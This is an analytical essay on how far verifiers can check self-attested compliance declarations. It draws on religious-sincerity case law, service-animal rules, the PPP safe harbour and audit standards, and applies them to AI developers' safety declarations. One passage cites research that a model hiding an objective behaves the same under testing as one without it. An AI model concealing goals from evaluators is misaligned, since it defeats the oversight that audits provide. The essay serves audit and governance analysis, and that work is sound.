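# Limits on checking self-attested compliance declarations, and what they mean for AI safety audits

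## What a declaration claims and what a verifier can check

A self-attested compliance declaration is a statement in which a person or company certifies that it meets a rule. Taxpayers make one when they sign a return, borrowers make one when they state their income on a loan form, and developers of AI models now make them about safety. The declarant is whoever makes the statement, and the verifier is anyone whose job is to check it, such as a court, regulator, lender or auditor. The word "certify" can mislead here because certification can also mean a finding by an independent body that a system meets criteria set in advance. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, repeats that definition. A self-attested declaration has no independent body behind it, so outsiders have only the declarant's word until someone checks it.

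Rules and contracts often restrict what verifiers may ask, see, test or conclude. Any such restriction is a scrutiny limit. The strictest kind, a full bar, stops the verifier from examining anything beyond the declaration itself. Limits can protect privacy, conscience or trade secrets, and they save money, but they also let some false declarations through. When are they justified? How do declarants exploit them? And how much can independent auditors establish about AI developers' safety declarations?

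Suppose a developer publishes this sentence: "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities under our published framework and found the risk acceptable." Dangerous capabilities might include breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework is a document describing how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

### Four claims in one sentence

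The sentence combines a fact (we ran tests), a judgement (the risk is acceptable), a belief (we think so) and a promise (we will keep to the framework). Financial auditors break statements down in the same way. Under *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies, managers who present accounts as fair make several assertions, some of them only by implication.

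The fact of whether the tests were run is the easiest part to check, because testing leaves traces such as logs, output files, bills for computing time, and people who remember doing it. Missing logs, logs dated after the model's release, or logs from a different version of the model would count against the claim. The phrase "under our published framework" adds more to check, because a framework may require particular tests at particular times, and a developer could have run many tests without running those.

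The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) lists several ways to check whether a procedure was followed, including inspecting records, watching staff perform it, questioning them and repeating it independently. It warns that answers from staff are never enough by themselves, and that people may work differently while an auditor watches. Independent repetition can be applied well to AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of leading AI developers, in which auditors would rerun a sample of a company's internal tests to check whether its staff carried them out as described.

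The judgement that "the risk is acceptable" is harder to check, because it combines an estimate of the risk with a threshold for how much risk is tolerable. The estimate covers how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. Evidence can refute it. For example, an outsider might get the model to do something that the developer's tests had suggested it could not do. The threshold is not a fact about the model, but a verifier can ask whether the estimated risk falls within the developer's own threshold, or whether that threshold is sensible. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes these two questions. A compliance review establishes whether a company follows its framework, and an adequacy review establishes whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. A developer with a lax framework could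 easily pass a compliance review and still fail an adequacy review.

Even careful tests may not support the estimate. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine what output tests can show. If a model writes working attack code, the test has shown that it has that capability. If a model shows no sign of a hidden objective, the test has shown much less, because a model that conceals such an objective under testing leaves the same record as a model without one. This is a position paper, but the point is logical and does not depend on the paper's survey of AI laws. Seth and Sankarapu accept that output tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as bounds on bias or on a specific capability, and they note that a claim with weak support may still be true. A verifier may therefore be able to refute the invented declaration's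 claim that "the risk is acceptable" with one good demonstration, while no number of clean test results would quite prove it.

US securities law offers a close parallel for the belief in a declaration. The company Omnicare said in a filing with the securities regulator that it believed its pharmaceutical contracts complied with the law, according to Quimbee's case brief *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*. Investors sued, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a pure opinion in such a filing is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it later proves wrong, as Faegre Drinker's law firm summary *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains. But every statement of belief still contains the factual claim that the speaker actually holds the belief, according to another law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *High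 Court Announces New Standard for Opinion Statements*.

So the evidence against a declared belief is mostly in a company's internal records and messages. If the executive who signed a declaration that the risk was acceptable had written that the model was too dangerous to release, that message would be evidence that the declaration was insincere. Test results alone would not show this, although a declared belief that contradicted results the signatory had received would be suspicious. A company's declaration is harder to check than an individual's because people within the company may disagree. The verifier first has to decide whose belief counts, since the safety team may think the risk unacceptable while the chief executive thinks it acceptable.

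The example does not state the promise. Readers infer it, because a company that publishes a framework and cites it presumably means to go on following it. No log can show that a promise is false on the day the developer makes it. A verifier can instead look for signs that the developer never intended to keep it or never could, such as a launch calendar that leaves no time for the required tests or a testing team of two. Financial auditors face the same difficulty, and the PCAOB points them to separate requirements where an assumption depends on a company's "intent and ability" to do something. Abandoning the framework a year later would break the promise but would not show that it was insincere, since plans change.

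### The truth test and the sincerity test

A truth test checks whether what the declarant said is true, and a sincerity test checks whether the declarant believes it. Philosophers of lying have long recognised that the results can differ. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar says something he believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it. The statement can be a lie even if it is true. Someone who believes the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and says so is not lying, even if there are no weapons. Conversely, in a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so Ibbieta's statement is true, but he has still lied.

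This gives four combinations for the claim that the model's risk is acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" means acceptable under the framework's own threshold.

| The declaration is | Example | Truth test | Sincerity test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and sincere | The risk is below the line, and the signatory thinks so | Passes | Passes |
| False and sincere | The tests missed a capability, and the signatory trusts them | Fails | Passes |
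| False and insincere | The signatory knows about the capability and signs anyway | Fails | Fails |
| True and insincere | The signatory thinks the model is dangerous, signs anyway, and is wrong about the danger | Passes | Fails |

A verifier who is allowed to test only sincerity, as courts often are with claims of religious conscience, will accept every honest mistake. That is harmless when a declaration is about what someone believes, because the belief is all there is to check. It matters a great deal when the declaration concerns a hazard, because an overlooked capability can do as much damage as a concealed one. A verifier who tests only truth will miss the executive who, like Ibbieta in Sartre's "The Wall," lies and happens to be right. He has done no harm with this model, but his next declaration deserves less trust, and the truth test alone won't reveal that.

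The table assumes that both tests work. In practice, a modest truth test is better at catching an honest mistake than a lie, even though a lie fails both tests in the table. A declarant who makes an honest mistake leaves the evidence in place, while a dishonest one has every reason to remove it. Brundage and colleagues distinguish error (unintentional misstatement) from fraud (intentional deception) and grade audits on a four-step scale by how much confidence they can give. They expect audits on the lower two steps to detect some errors but to be less likely to detect fraud. On the lowest step, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value.

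### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can pass both tests and still mislead. For example, a developer might test its public model thoroughly and correctly declare that "this model" poses low risk, while its staff use a second version that has fewer safeguards and that the company has never tested. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the untested version, which a reader would want to know about.

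"Palter" is philosophers' term for a truthful statement made to deceive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. On the traditional definition, Mary has not lied, and neither has someone who keeps quiet. A sincerity test that checks only whether people believe what they said would clear them both.

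Securities law partly addresses this gap by treating omission as a separate fault. The statute at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council* (2014) covers both untrue statements of material fact and the omission of facts needed to keep a statement from misleading. The Court applied the omission rule to opinions too. According to Faegre Drinker's summary of the ruling, a sincere opinion can still create liability if the filing left out material facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion. By analogy, "found the risk acceptable" suggests that someone looked into the matter properly. If the finding rested on one afternoon of testing, omitting that fact would mislead even readers who agreed with the conclusion. The statute itself, however, governs registration statements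 for securities, not safety claims in general.

Checking that a declaration is complete takes different work from checking that it is correct. The PCAOB distinguishes the assertion that recorded transactions occurred from the assertion that the accounts include every transaction they should. It requires auditors who rely on information from a company to test whether that information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over both. Suppose a developer hands over a list of forty tests. A verifier who picks ten and asks for the logs may discover that one of them never took place. But sampling the list cannot reveal a forty-first test that went badly and that somebody left off. To find that test, the verifier needs evidence that the developer did not prepare for the declaration, such as records of all the computing power the company used, or an employee willing to talk.

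Brundage and colleagues propose both, along with random sampling of logs. They think an audit at the second step of their scale could catch a company that reports only its favourable test results. Detecting selective disclosure about a company's systems and practices in general requires an audit at the top step, which they judged infeasible in January 2026. They also point out that an audit, like a declaration, can mislead by omission. An audit may correctly find that a company controls its flagship product well but miss a riskier system, which would mislead anyone who takes the finding as a verdict on the whole company.

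### Four places where a limit can fall

Some limits on scrutiny restrict the questions verifiers can ask, while others restrict the evidence they can see, the conclusions they can draw or the findings they can publish.

The first limit is on which questions the verifier may ask. A rule might let the verifier ask whether the developer believes the risk is acceptable, but not whether the risk is acceptable. A contract might let an auditor check whether the company followed its framework, but not assess the framework's quality. The auditor could then do flawless work without being able to say whether the model is safe.

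Other limits restrict the evidence a verifier sees without narrowing the question. Homewood and colleagues sort what a reviewer might see into four kinds: structural (organisation charts, published policies), procedural (internal reports), operational (staff interviews) and technical (codebases, monitoring systems). The most minimal review they describe uses only structural sources. From those a verifier could learn that the developer has a testing team, but not whether the team ever tested this model. Companies do have real reasons to withhold material. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020, and suggest that companies protect themselves partly by choosing what to share. But a company with something to hide would also withhold material and cite security as the reason.

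A safe harbour can also limit what a verifier may conclude, even when the verifier has every document. It is a rule that treats the declarant as compliant, or as acting in good faith, once the declarant meets stated conditions. If the condition is that the developer has published a framework and signed a declaration, the verifier must find the developer compliant whatever the model can do. Seth and Sankarapu make the related point that a company may satisfy the letter of a statute through self-attestation while its underlying claim remains hard for outsiders to check.

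Rules about what a verifier may conclude matter most when the evidence doesn't settle the question. NTIA would make those who release AI systems responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed, so unresolved doubt would count against the developer. Under a presumption of good faith, the same doubt would count in the developer's favor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, which they describe as established practice in other fields of auditing. If a rule forbids that inference, a developer with bad test results does better by refusing to show them.

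The last limit is on publication. Homewood and colleagues list options ranging from no disclosure, through a bare acknowledgement that a review took place, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. A bare acknowledgement doesn't show whether the developer passed. Brundage and colleagues accept summaries or redacted reports for the public, as long as the board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full text. Unlike a bar on questions, a limit on publication leaves someone outside the company who knows the answer. How useful this is depends on whether the auditor may tell a regulator.

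## Legal rules that stop a verifier from looking behind a declaration

The law's strictest limits on checking a declaration protect claims of conscience. When someone in the United States seeks a religious exemption from a rule, a court may examine whether they sincerely hold the belief, but not whether the belief is true. This distinction dates from a fraud trial in the 1940s.

### The Ballard case

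Guy Ballard led the "I AM" religious movement and taught that he was a divine messenger who could heal the incurably ill. After he died, federal prosecutors charged his widow Edna and son Donald with mail fraud, alleging that they had collected more than $3 million through religious claims they knew were false. The charge required a knowing intent to defraud. It rested on 18 statements, most of them about religious belief, according to MTSU's *United States v. Ballard*, a university encyclopedia entry. The trial judge told the jurors to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed in the events the Ballards described, and not to speculate about whether those events had happened, and the jurors convicted them.

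An appeals court reversed the Ballards' conviction, holding that because the indictment called their claims false, prosecutors had to prove them false. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1944. Justice Douglas wrote for the majority that "men may believe what they cannot prove," reasoning that if a jury could decide whether the Ballards' doctrines were true, it could do the same for any sect's.

Lawyers usually cite the case for both halves of the rule, but the Court squarely decided only that juries may not judge whether a belief is true. Chapman (2017), in *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity*, reads the case as strongly implying that juries may judge sincerity, since the Court twice declined to adopt a dissenter's argument that they may not. In 1965 the Court said explicitly that whether a belief is "truly held" must be resolved in every case of conscientious objection to the draft. The Court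 threw out the Ballards' indictment in 1946 for an unrelated reason, which was that the trial court had kept women off the grand jury.

Chief Justice Stone, dissenting, thought the Ballards' declarations of faith included some ordinary factual claims that prosecutors should be allowed to disprove. In his view, they could show that nobody had been healed, or that the defendant had never been in San Francisco, where he claimed to have met St. Germain.

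Justice Jackson, dissenting in the other direction, agreed that courts could not judge whether the beliefs were true, but wanted to stop them from judging sincerity as well. He argued that the best evidence that people lied is usually that what they described never happened, so a court that ignores truth gives up its best evidence of honesty. He also expected unbelievers on a jury to disbelieve a believer, and he did not know how much private doubt makes a preacher a fraud. Although he saw "nothing but humbug" in the Ballards' teachings, he would have dismissed the case.

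Most legal scholars have sided with Jackson, but Chapman tries to answer him. If a home seller says he thought the deck was sound and it then collapses, the collapse is only weak evidence that he lied. Whether his belief was reasonable matters more. Chapman therefore accepts that a religious belief's implausibility is evidence of insincerity, but he would have judges forbid jurors to use it while admitting all other evidence. Jackson thought the teachings were humbug and still worried about treating the defendants fairly, which suggests that other people can also keep their disbelief from biasing them. Private doubt is a smaller problem because the charge was knowing fraud, and a believer who has doubts does not know that his claims are false.

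This answers Jackson in principle, but its success depends on whether judges and jurors can ignore how strange a belief sounds to them, which is partly an empirical question.

### How courts test sincerity

In an example from Adams and Barmore's *Questioning Sincerity*, a man claims a religious objection to eating broccoli but knowingly eats it every week. A court may consider what he eats, but not whether eating broccoli is wrong. Adams and Barmore find that when judging sincerity, courts rely mainly on evidence of a motive to lie and of conduct that doesn't fit the professed belief.

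Many of the cases come from drug prosecutions. The founding members of the Church of Cognizance, which taught that marijuana was a deity and a sacrament, argued that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA) protected them. RFRA exempts people from federal rules that substantially burden their religious exercise, unless the government shows that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *United States v. Quaintance* (2010). The defendants considered themselves in the marijuana "business," and they had an obvious motive to claim the exemption because it could keep them out of prison.

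Motive can also count in a claimant's favour. Adams and Barmore describe a 1995 case in which a prisoner had spent more than three and a half years in medical confinement for what he said were religious reasons. The court had little reason to doubt his sincerity, given how much he had endured for his belief.

In wildlife cases, courts have similarly rejected religious claims from defendants who possessed and traded in eagle feathers or imported parts of endangered African primates. In *United States v. Adeyemo* (2008), which Chapman recounts, a man charged with importing leopard skins without a permit said he needed them for a Yoruba initiation ceremony. Experts confirmed that the religion used such skins. But the man had told investigators he was Catholic, and a purported friend said the man sold African items to followers of Santeria, a related faith, and then moved to the other side of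 the room because he disliked their religion. The judge thought he could not decide whether the man was sincere without hearing him testify, and denied the exemption on other grounds.

Weighing this evidence doesn't require an opinion about whether leopard skins have sacred power, but it does require some care, because people change their minds and fall short of their ideals. Chapman suggests asking whether a claim fits the person's religious biography, including any conversions and lapses. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), a man first sought a draft exemption as a farmer, promising to raise more food for the war effort, and also said that he objected to war. He later sought exemption as a minister and refused even noncombatant service, saying that the boy who makes the snowballs is as responsible as the boy who throws them. The Supreme Court let the draft board's refusal stand. Chapman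 calls it a close case that the board could reasonably have decided either way.

Judges don't always limit themselves to whether a belief is sincere. In *United States v. Kuch* (1968), another drug case, the judge called a church's catechism "full of goofy nonsense, contradictions, and irreverent expressions" and concluded that the church imitated religion for tactical reasons. Irreverence in a church's handbook is fair evidence of how seriously members take their religion. "Nonsense" sounds more like a judgment of the doctrine, and Jackson had predicted that sincerity and doctrine would be hard to judge separately.

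Courts can test a company's sincerity in much the same way. Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, won an exemption in 2014 from a federal rule that required employee health plans to cover contraceptives. Nobody disputed its owners' sincerity. Adams and Barmore point out that the exemption was unlikely to save the company money, and that the company already gave up millions of dollars in sales by closing on Sundays. It had previously paid for some of the contraceptives it later objected to, but the owners said they hadn't known. If the government had contested their sincerity, the court could have looked at internal records of the company's decisions. Hobby Lobby had few owners, and they agreed with one another. Adams and Barmore leave open how a court would determine the religious belief of a company with thousands of shareholders.

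### How often courts find insincerity

The largest count is in Wang's *Religion as Disobedience* (2023), which reviewed nearly 350 federal cases under RFRA and a companion statute that covers prisoners. The Supreme Court had not found any claimant insincere in thirty years, and claimants passed the sincerity test in 93% of the 291 cases before federal appeals courts. Wang concludes that the sincerity requirement has become meaningless.

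The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Wang contrasts the 93% with the rates at which discrimination plaintiffs carry their burden at trial, which are 27% in employment cases and about 60% in disability cases. But sincerity is only one element of a religious claim, and governments often concede it, perhaps because the claimant is plainly sincere, because insincerity is hard to prove, or because challenging a popular faith is bad politics. Nobody knows how many of the claimants were lying, so a 93% pass rate could reflect either a lax test or mostly honest claimants.

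Wang's figures on who fails the sincerity test are more troubling. Courts were nearly nine times as likely to find claimants insincere when they had no lawyer. The comparison rests on a small number of failures, and some of the difference may arise because lawyers decline weak cases. But people without lawyers are also worse at presenting their history and explaining apparent contradictions, and the test depends heavily on both.

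Mohammadi's *Sincerity, Religious Questions, and the Accommodation Claims of Muslim Prisoners* found that judges in dozens of federal cases brought by Muslim prisoners frequently asked what Islam teaches, although the law bars them from doing so. Some relied on religious experts or examined religious texts, and others asked whether fellow Muslims thought the practice necessary. Claims were more likely to succeed when Islamic doctrine supported them. The paper is a close reading of selected cases, so it doesn't give a rate for all prisoners, but it shows that trial courts often fail to keep the two tests apart.

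Mohammadi would change the doctrine to match what judges do. If a prisoner said that Islam required a five-course dinner every night, the court would ask whether a Muslim could plausibly need one, instead of trying to determine what the prisoner actually believed. This test would be more candid and easier to apply. But it would also admit the evidence that Chapman wants to exclude, and it would disadvantage people whose beliefs differ from those of others in their faith.

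### The case for the limit and the case against it

The main argument for the limit is that officials should not decide which religious doctrines are correct. If a court chose between two readings of scripture, it would put the government's power behind one of them. Chapman imagines a prisoner whose religion forbids touching another person's hair trimmings, and who concludes that he must never shave in case someone else touches his trimmings. Even if everyone else in his faith thought this absurd, a court could not tell him he had misunderstood his religion, though it could ask whether he believed what he was saying.

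Another argument is that questioning is hardest on people with unfamiliar beliefs. Adams and Barmore quote an appeals court's observation that people struggle to accept that anyone could sincerely hold a "fanciful or incredible belief." Mohammadi recounts that when Black Muslim prisoners sued over religious rights in the 1960s, judges described the Nation of Islam as a gang and a "cult or sham religion." The legal scholar Kathleen Brady therefore argues that courts should find insincerity only when a claimant's words and behaviour unmistakably conflict. Chapman thinks this would let through too many false claims. He also calls the fear of biased juries unproven, because juries tend to be more diverse than judges. But he offers no direct evidence about juries in sincerity cases, and Mohammadi's cases suggest that judges, at least, can be biased against unfamiliar beliefs.

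Sincerity hearings are also intrusive. A hostile lawyer may make a claimant explain lapses in observance or describe a conversion, and one court described the task as delving into a claimant's "most veiled motivations." During argument in Hobby Lobby, Justice Sotomayor called the sincerity inquiry "the most dangerous piece" of the analysis. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg went further, arguing that courts should accept claims of sincerity as true.

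Chapman replies that refusing to ask about sincerity also does harm. If a man fakes a religious objection to military service, another man goes in his place. Legislatures have tried to reduce the incentive to lie by making objectors perform alternative service, but some incentive remains. Doubts that a judge is not allowed to voice can also affect other parts of a decision, a problem Chapman calls "suspicion creep." In a 1995 marijuana case, the judge wrote that he had not scrutinised the defendant's sincerity, although he suspected that the man knew the legal value of calling his beliefs religious. Chapman thinks judges with such doubts may instead define "religion" or "burden" more narrowly, which would hurt honest claimants in later cases. He admits this is hard to show because judges rarely say they are doing it.

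In the leopard-skin case, the judge openly counted the risk of false claims from other people as a reason to refuse exemptions even to sincere believers. If courts can't screen out false claims, governments have a better argument for granting no exemptions at all.

The Little Sisters of the Poor, an order of Catholic nuns who care for the elderly, raised a different problem when they challenged the contraceptive rule. Religious non-profits could opt out by giving notice of their objection, and others would then arrange the coverage. The nuns said that even giving notice would make them complicit. The dispute was over whether this burden was "substantial," as RFRA requires, and whether a court had to take their word for that, not over their sincerity. The law professor Frederick Mark Gedicks argued that a court did not have to, because nobody may be the judge in their own cause. If claimants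 decide both what they believe and whether the law burdens them enough to excuse them, the court has little left to decide on their side of the case.

Gedicks would have courts use secular law to assess religious burdens as well as secular ones. Chapman thinks this is unnecessary, because in such cases the burden is the threatened fine, which a court can measure without judging anyone's theology. His answer keeps courts out of religious doctrine but only partly resolves Gedicks's worry, because almost anyone with a sincere objection to a rule with heavy penalties would then count as substantially burdened, and the government would have to justify the rule each time.

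### Two questions about a dog

The US rule on service animals restricts verifiers more tightly in one respect, because it limits them to two questions. Under the Justice Department's regulations for the Americans with Disabilities Act, a service animal is a dog individually trained to do work or perform tasks for a person with a disability. Staff at a shop or restaurant may ask whether the dog is required because of a disability and what work or task it is trained to perform. They may not ask about the nature or extent of the disability, or demand papers showing that the dog is trained, certified or licensed. When the answers are obvious, as when a dog is guiding a blind person, they generally may not ask even those two questions.

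Staff can check only whether the answer, if true, would meet the definition, not whether it is true or sincere. The answer qualifies if the owner says that the dog fetches medicine, but not if she says it keeps her company, because the regulations exclude comfort and emotional support. Staff can therefore identify an owner who has misunderstood the rule, but not someone who has learned what to say.

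The limit makes sense because a disabled person may visit a dozen places in a day, and without the rule a waiter or cashier at any of them could ask for her medical history. Requiring papers would also burden disabled people who trained their dogs themselves, which the law allows. A false answer usually does limited damage because staff can still respond to the dog's behaviour. They may have the dog removed if it is not housebroken, or if it is out of control and the handler does not take effective action, though they must still offer to serve the person without it.

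### Loans under $2 million

Legal rules can limit what a verifier may conclude, as they did in the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to US businesses during the pandemic. Each applicant had to certify in good faith that economic uncertainty made the loan necessary to support its ongoing operations. In May 2020 the Small Business Administration (SBA), which ran the program, announced that it would deem any borrower with loans of less than $2 million to have made that certification in good faith. Loans to affiliated companies counted together, so a business could not stay below the threshold by splitting its borrowing among them.

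Because the safe harbour uses the word "deem", the SBA would treat a small borrower's statement of need as honest even if the borrower had ample savings and knew it did not need the money. The only condition is the size of the loan.

The SBA explained in the same announcement that smaller borrowers were less likely to have had other sources of cash, so their claims of need were more likely to be true. It also said that certainty would help them keep and rehire workers, and that it had limited capacity for audits and expected better returns from reviewing large loans. These reasons would be weaker if most small borrowers had been lying or if their claims had been easy to check. Disproving the certification would also have been slow because its wording was vague. "Necessary" could mean that a business would otherwise close or only that its owner was worried.

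The safe harbour applied only to the certification of need. It did not excuse a borrower that invented employees or inflated its payroll, and the SBA could review a loan of any size for such problems. Larger borrowers were not presumed dishonest and could still show an adequate basis for their claim of need. If the SBA found that they had none, it would seek repayment, but a borrower that repaid after being notified would face no further SBA enforcement over that certification. The announcement came about six weeks after lending began, so only later applicants could have known when they signed that nobody would question their need.

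Bankruptcy law has a similar presumption for religious gifts. According to Adams and Barmore, Congress in effect presumed that a bankrupt person's earlier donations were sincere if they came to less than 15% of income or matched the person's usual pattern of giving. This limit is weaker than the SBA's because creditors can still recover a gift of any size by proving that the donor meant to cheat them.

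### Written representations in financial auditing

Financial auditors also collect signed declarations, but they can't rely on them alone. Near the end of an audit, managers sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant information and recorded every transaction. Under ISA 580, the international standard on these statements, called written representations, they are necessary evidence but are not sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. Even if the auditor trusts the managers, their letter does not reduce the other evidence the auditor must gather.

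Under AS 2805, the PCAOB's corresponding US standard, management's representation letter is part of the evidence but does not replace audit procedures. If other evidence contradicts a representation, the auditor must investigate and reconsider whether the representation is reliable. If managers refuse to sign the letter, the auditor cannot give the accounts a clean opinion and will ordinarily either resign or decline to give any opinion.

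The letter is worth requiring even though it proves little, because signing it forces managers to say clearly what they are claiming and makes it harder for them to blame a misunderstanding later. It carries more weight on matters that only managers know. The PCAOB gives the example of a plan to discontinue a line of business, where an auditor may find little other evidence of what management intends. Even then, the auditor would be suspicious if the company had just hired fifty people to work in that business.

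### Which reasons apply to a company's factual claims

The argument about religious doctrine mostly doesn't apply when a company makes a factual claim. An auditor can ask an AI developer for its test logs without judging a religious question. The closest thing to doctrine in a safety declaration is the threshold for acceptable risk, which an auditor has no special authority to set. That could justify limiting the auditor to a compliance review, but not leaving the threshold to the company alone, since many of the people exposed to the risk had no part in choosing it.

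The concern for vulnerable claimants applies only weakly to AI developers. A large developer has lawyers and a compliance department, so it is much more like the claimants who nearly always passed in Wang's cases than the prisoners who failed. A small company with poor records might struggle to prove it did careful work, but it needs help with record-keeping more than protection from questions.

Privacy does matter in AI audits too, because companies have trade secrets and security measures to protect, and their employees have private messages. But a company can show its records to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, whereas a shopper asked to prove she needs her service dog would have to reveal her medical history to a stranger with no duty to keep it secret. Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to restrict who sees the evidence and what they publish, but a much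 weaker reason to keep it from everyone.

Audits take time and money. The SBA handled millions of loans, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator could afford to examine each of them. The SBA's rule also covered only loans under $2 million, which limited the loss from a single lie about need. The harm from a false statement about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has no such limit, and nobody can remove a model that misbehaves, as they could a dog.

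Gedicks's objection applies more strongly to a company than to the nuns. Adams and Barmore think a motive to lie should matter most when a business claims a religious exemption, especially if the exemption would save it money. A developer that cannot launch a product until it declares the product safe has such a motive. US state AI laws do not appear to bar all checking of such declarations, though some contain good-faith defences.

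The sincerity test is still useful for the beliefs and intentions in a company's declaration. If executives say they intend to keep following their safety framework, an auditor can reasonably give their word some weight, as with the plan to discontinue a line of business. But if they say the company ran last month's tests, their honesty cannot make up for missing logs.

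## How limits on scrutiny are gamed

### When a false declaration pays

A false declaration pays when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, or g > pF, where g is the gain, p is the probability that someone detects the falsehood and F is the penalty if they do. Suppose a false declaration is worth $10,000 and the penalty is $50,000. Lying pays if the chance of detection is 10%, because the expected penalty is $5,000, but not if the chance is 30%, which raises the expected penalty to $15,000.

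The reasoning comes from the economics of deterrence, which economists usually trace to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. It assumes that declarants care only about money and keep the gain even if they are caught. If they have to give it back, lying is profitable only when (1 − p)g > pF. Many people would not lie even if they had no chance of being caught, so the condition only identifies who has a financial incentive to lie.

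A fixed penalty can be small compared with the gain from a false declaration. A firm with $500 million in annual revenue, about where US state AI laws begin to treat a developer as large, takes in about $1.37 million a day. A $1 million fine therefore equals roughly seventeen and a half hours of revenue. If a false safety declaration let the firm launch a day early and gain a full day's revenue, lying would be profitable even if detection were certain. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine is $100,000, or less than two hours' revenue. This example exaggerates the daily gain, because revenue is not profit and one product rarely brings in all of a firm's income. A firm caught lying may also lose customers and face lawsuits, which belong in F. But an honest declaration could easily delay a launch by more than a day.

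Limits on scrutiny work by lowering p. Under a full bar the verifier adds nothing to p, which then depends only on leaks, whistleblowers and accidents. A declarant can make the first two less likely by telling fewer people. The government could try to compensate by raising the penalty F, but the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) shows how large F might have to be. A one-person business could generally borrow up to $20,833, and the government would forgive the loan if the owner spent it on permitted costs. In July 2022 John M. Griffin, a finance professor who studies fraud, told a congressional subcommittee that prosecutors had charged fewer than one in 10,000 of the loans his team considered suspicious (Griffin 2022, *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*). At those odds the penalty would have to exceed $208 million to outweigh the gain from one loan of that size.

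Actual penalties were serious but far smaller. GAO's *Fraud Schemes and Indicators in SBA Pandemic Programs*, a report by Congress's audit agency, counted 94 people sentenced by December 2021 in fraud cases from this program and a related one. Their prison sentences averaged about 37 months. The one-in-10,000 figure probably understates the real risk, since investigations take years and some of the suspicious loans were surely honest. Even if the true odds were a hundred times higher, the penalty would still have to be about $2 million.

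Raising p costs money, and economists have studied how to limit that cost. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, a lender can learn a borrower's true income only by paying to check it. The best contract has the lender check only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full, because a borrower gains nothing by falsely claiming to be able to repay. Verifiers can likewise concentrate on the declarations a liar would want to make. A developer's statement that its model is safe to release needs much more checking than a statement that the model is too dangerous to release.

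### What each test catches among 100 declarations

As another illustration with invented numbers, suppose that of 100 declarations, 80 are true and sincere, 12 are sincere mistakes and 8 are lies. Each of the two tests catches half the declarations of the kind it can detect, and neither flags a true one.

| Rule | Mistakes found (of 12) | Lies found (of 8) | False declarations that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
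| Full bar | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Sincerity test only | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Truth test only | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The truth test finds more false declarations than the sincerity test, but it doesn't distinguish lies from honest mistakes. Six of the ten false declarations it finds are mistakes, so a regulator that punished all ten declarants as liars would be wrong about most of them. The assumption that the test finds half of the eight lies is also optimistic, because liars hide evidence. But even if it found only two, it would still find eight false declarations in all, twice as many as the sincerity test.

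### Four ways to get past a verifier

When a verifier can examine only the wording of a declaration, applicants benefit from learning what to write. Reiss, in *Religious Exemptions to Vaccines and the Anti-Vax Movement*, documents people teaching others how to obtain religious exemptions from vaccine requirements. A lawyer promoted a webinar on getting the exemption "right" and winning approval. A student activist gave her followers five rules, one of which was to leave out COVID-19, side effects and scientific data and write about scripture and faith instead. Following that rule removes the evidence that would suggest a medical motive, though some of her followers may have had sincere religious objections and wanted help expressing them. Reiss objects that such a policy rewards people for lying well. A verifier can do better by asking about conduct, which is harder to coach. In The Conversation's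 *What's the law on vaccine exemptions?*, the law professor Douglas Laycock suggests asking whether claimants or their children have had other vaccines, though he warns that a "no" may show only a long-standing dislike of vaccines.

A declarant can also avoid learning whether its declaration is true. If an AI developer never tests whether its model can help someone break into a bank, its executives can sincerely declare that they know of no such ability. Suppose four of the eight liars in the illustration had chosen not to look. There would still be twenty false declarations, but sixteen would be mistakes and four would be lies. The truth test would still find ten false declarations, while the sincerity test would find two instead of four. US law partly addresses this problem. The False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who defraud it, counts deliberate ignorance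 and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. But a prosecutor still has to show that the ignorance was deliberate or reckless, and a company that never ran a test leaves few records of deciding not to run it.

Verifiers can have the same incentive not to check. Under the PPP, private lenders handled applications and the government guaranteed the loans. Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar (2023), in *Screen Now, Save Later?*, explain that a lender that had collected the borrower's attestations was safe from enforcement and penalties over the loan, and also earned a fee. Under the fee schedule they describe, a $20,833 loan brought the lender about $1,040 until February 2021 and $2,500 afterwards. A lender that investigated and turned away a suspicious applicant lost the fee without avoiding any other loss or penalty, though it may have protected its reputation. The Cato Institute's *Fintech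 Fraud or Federal Failure* blames this design for removing lenders' reason to review applications carefully.

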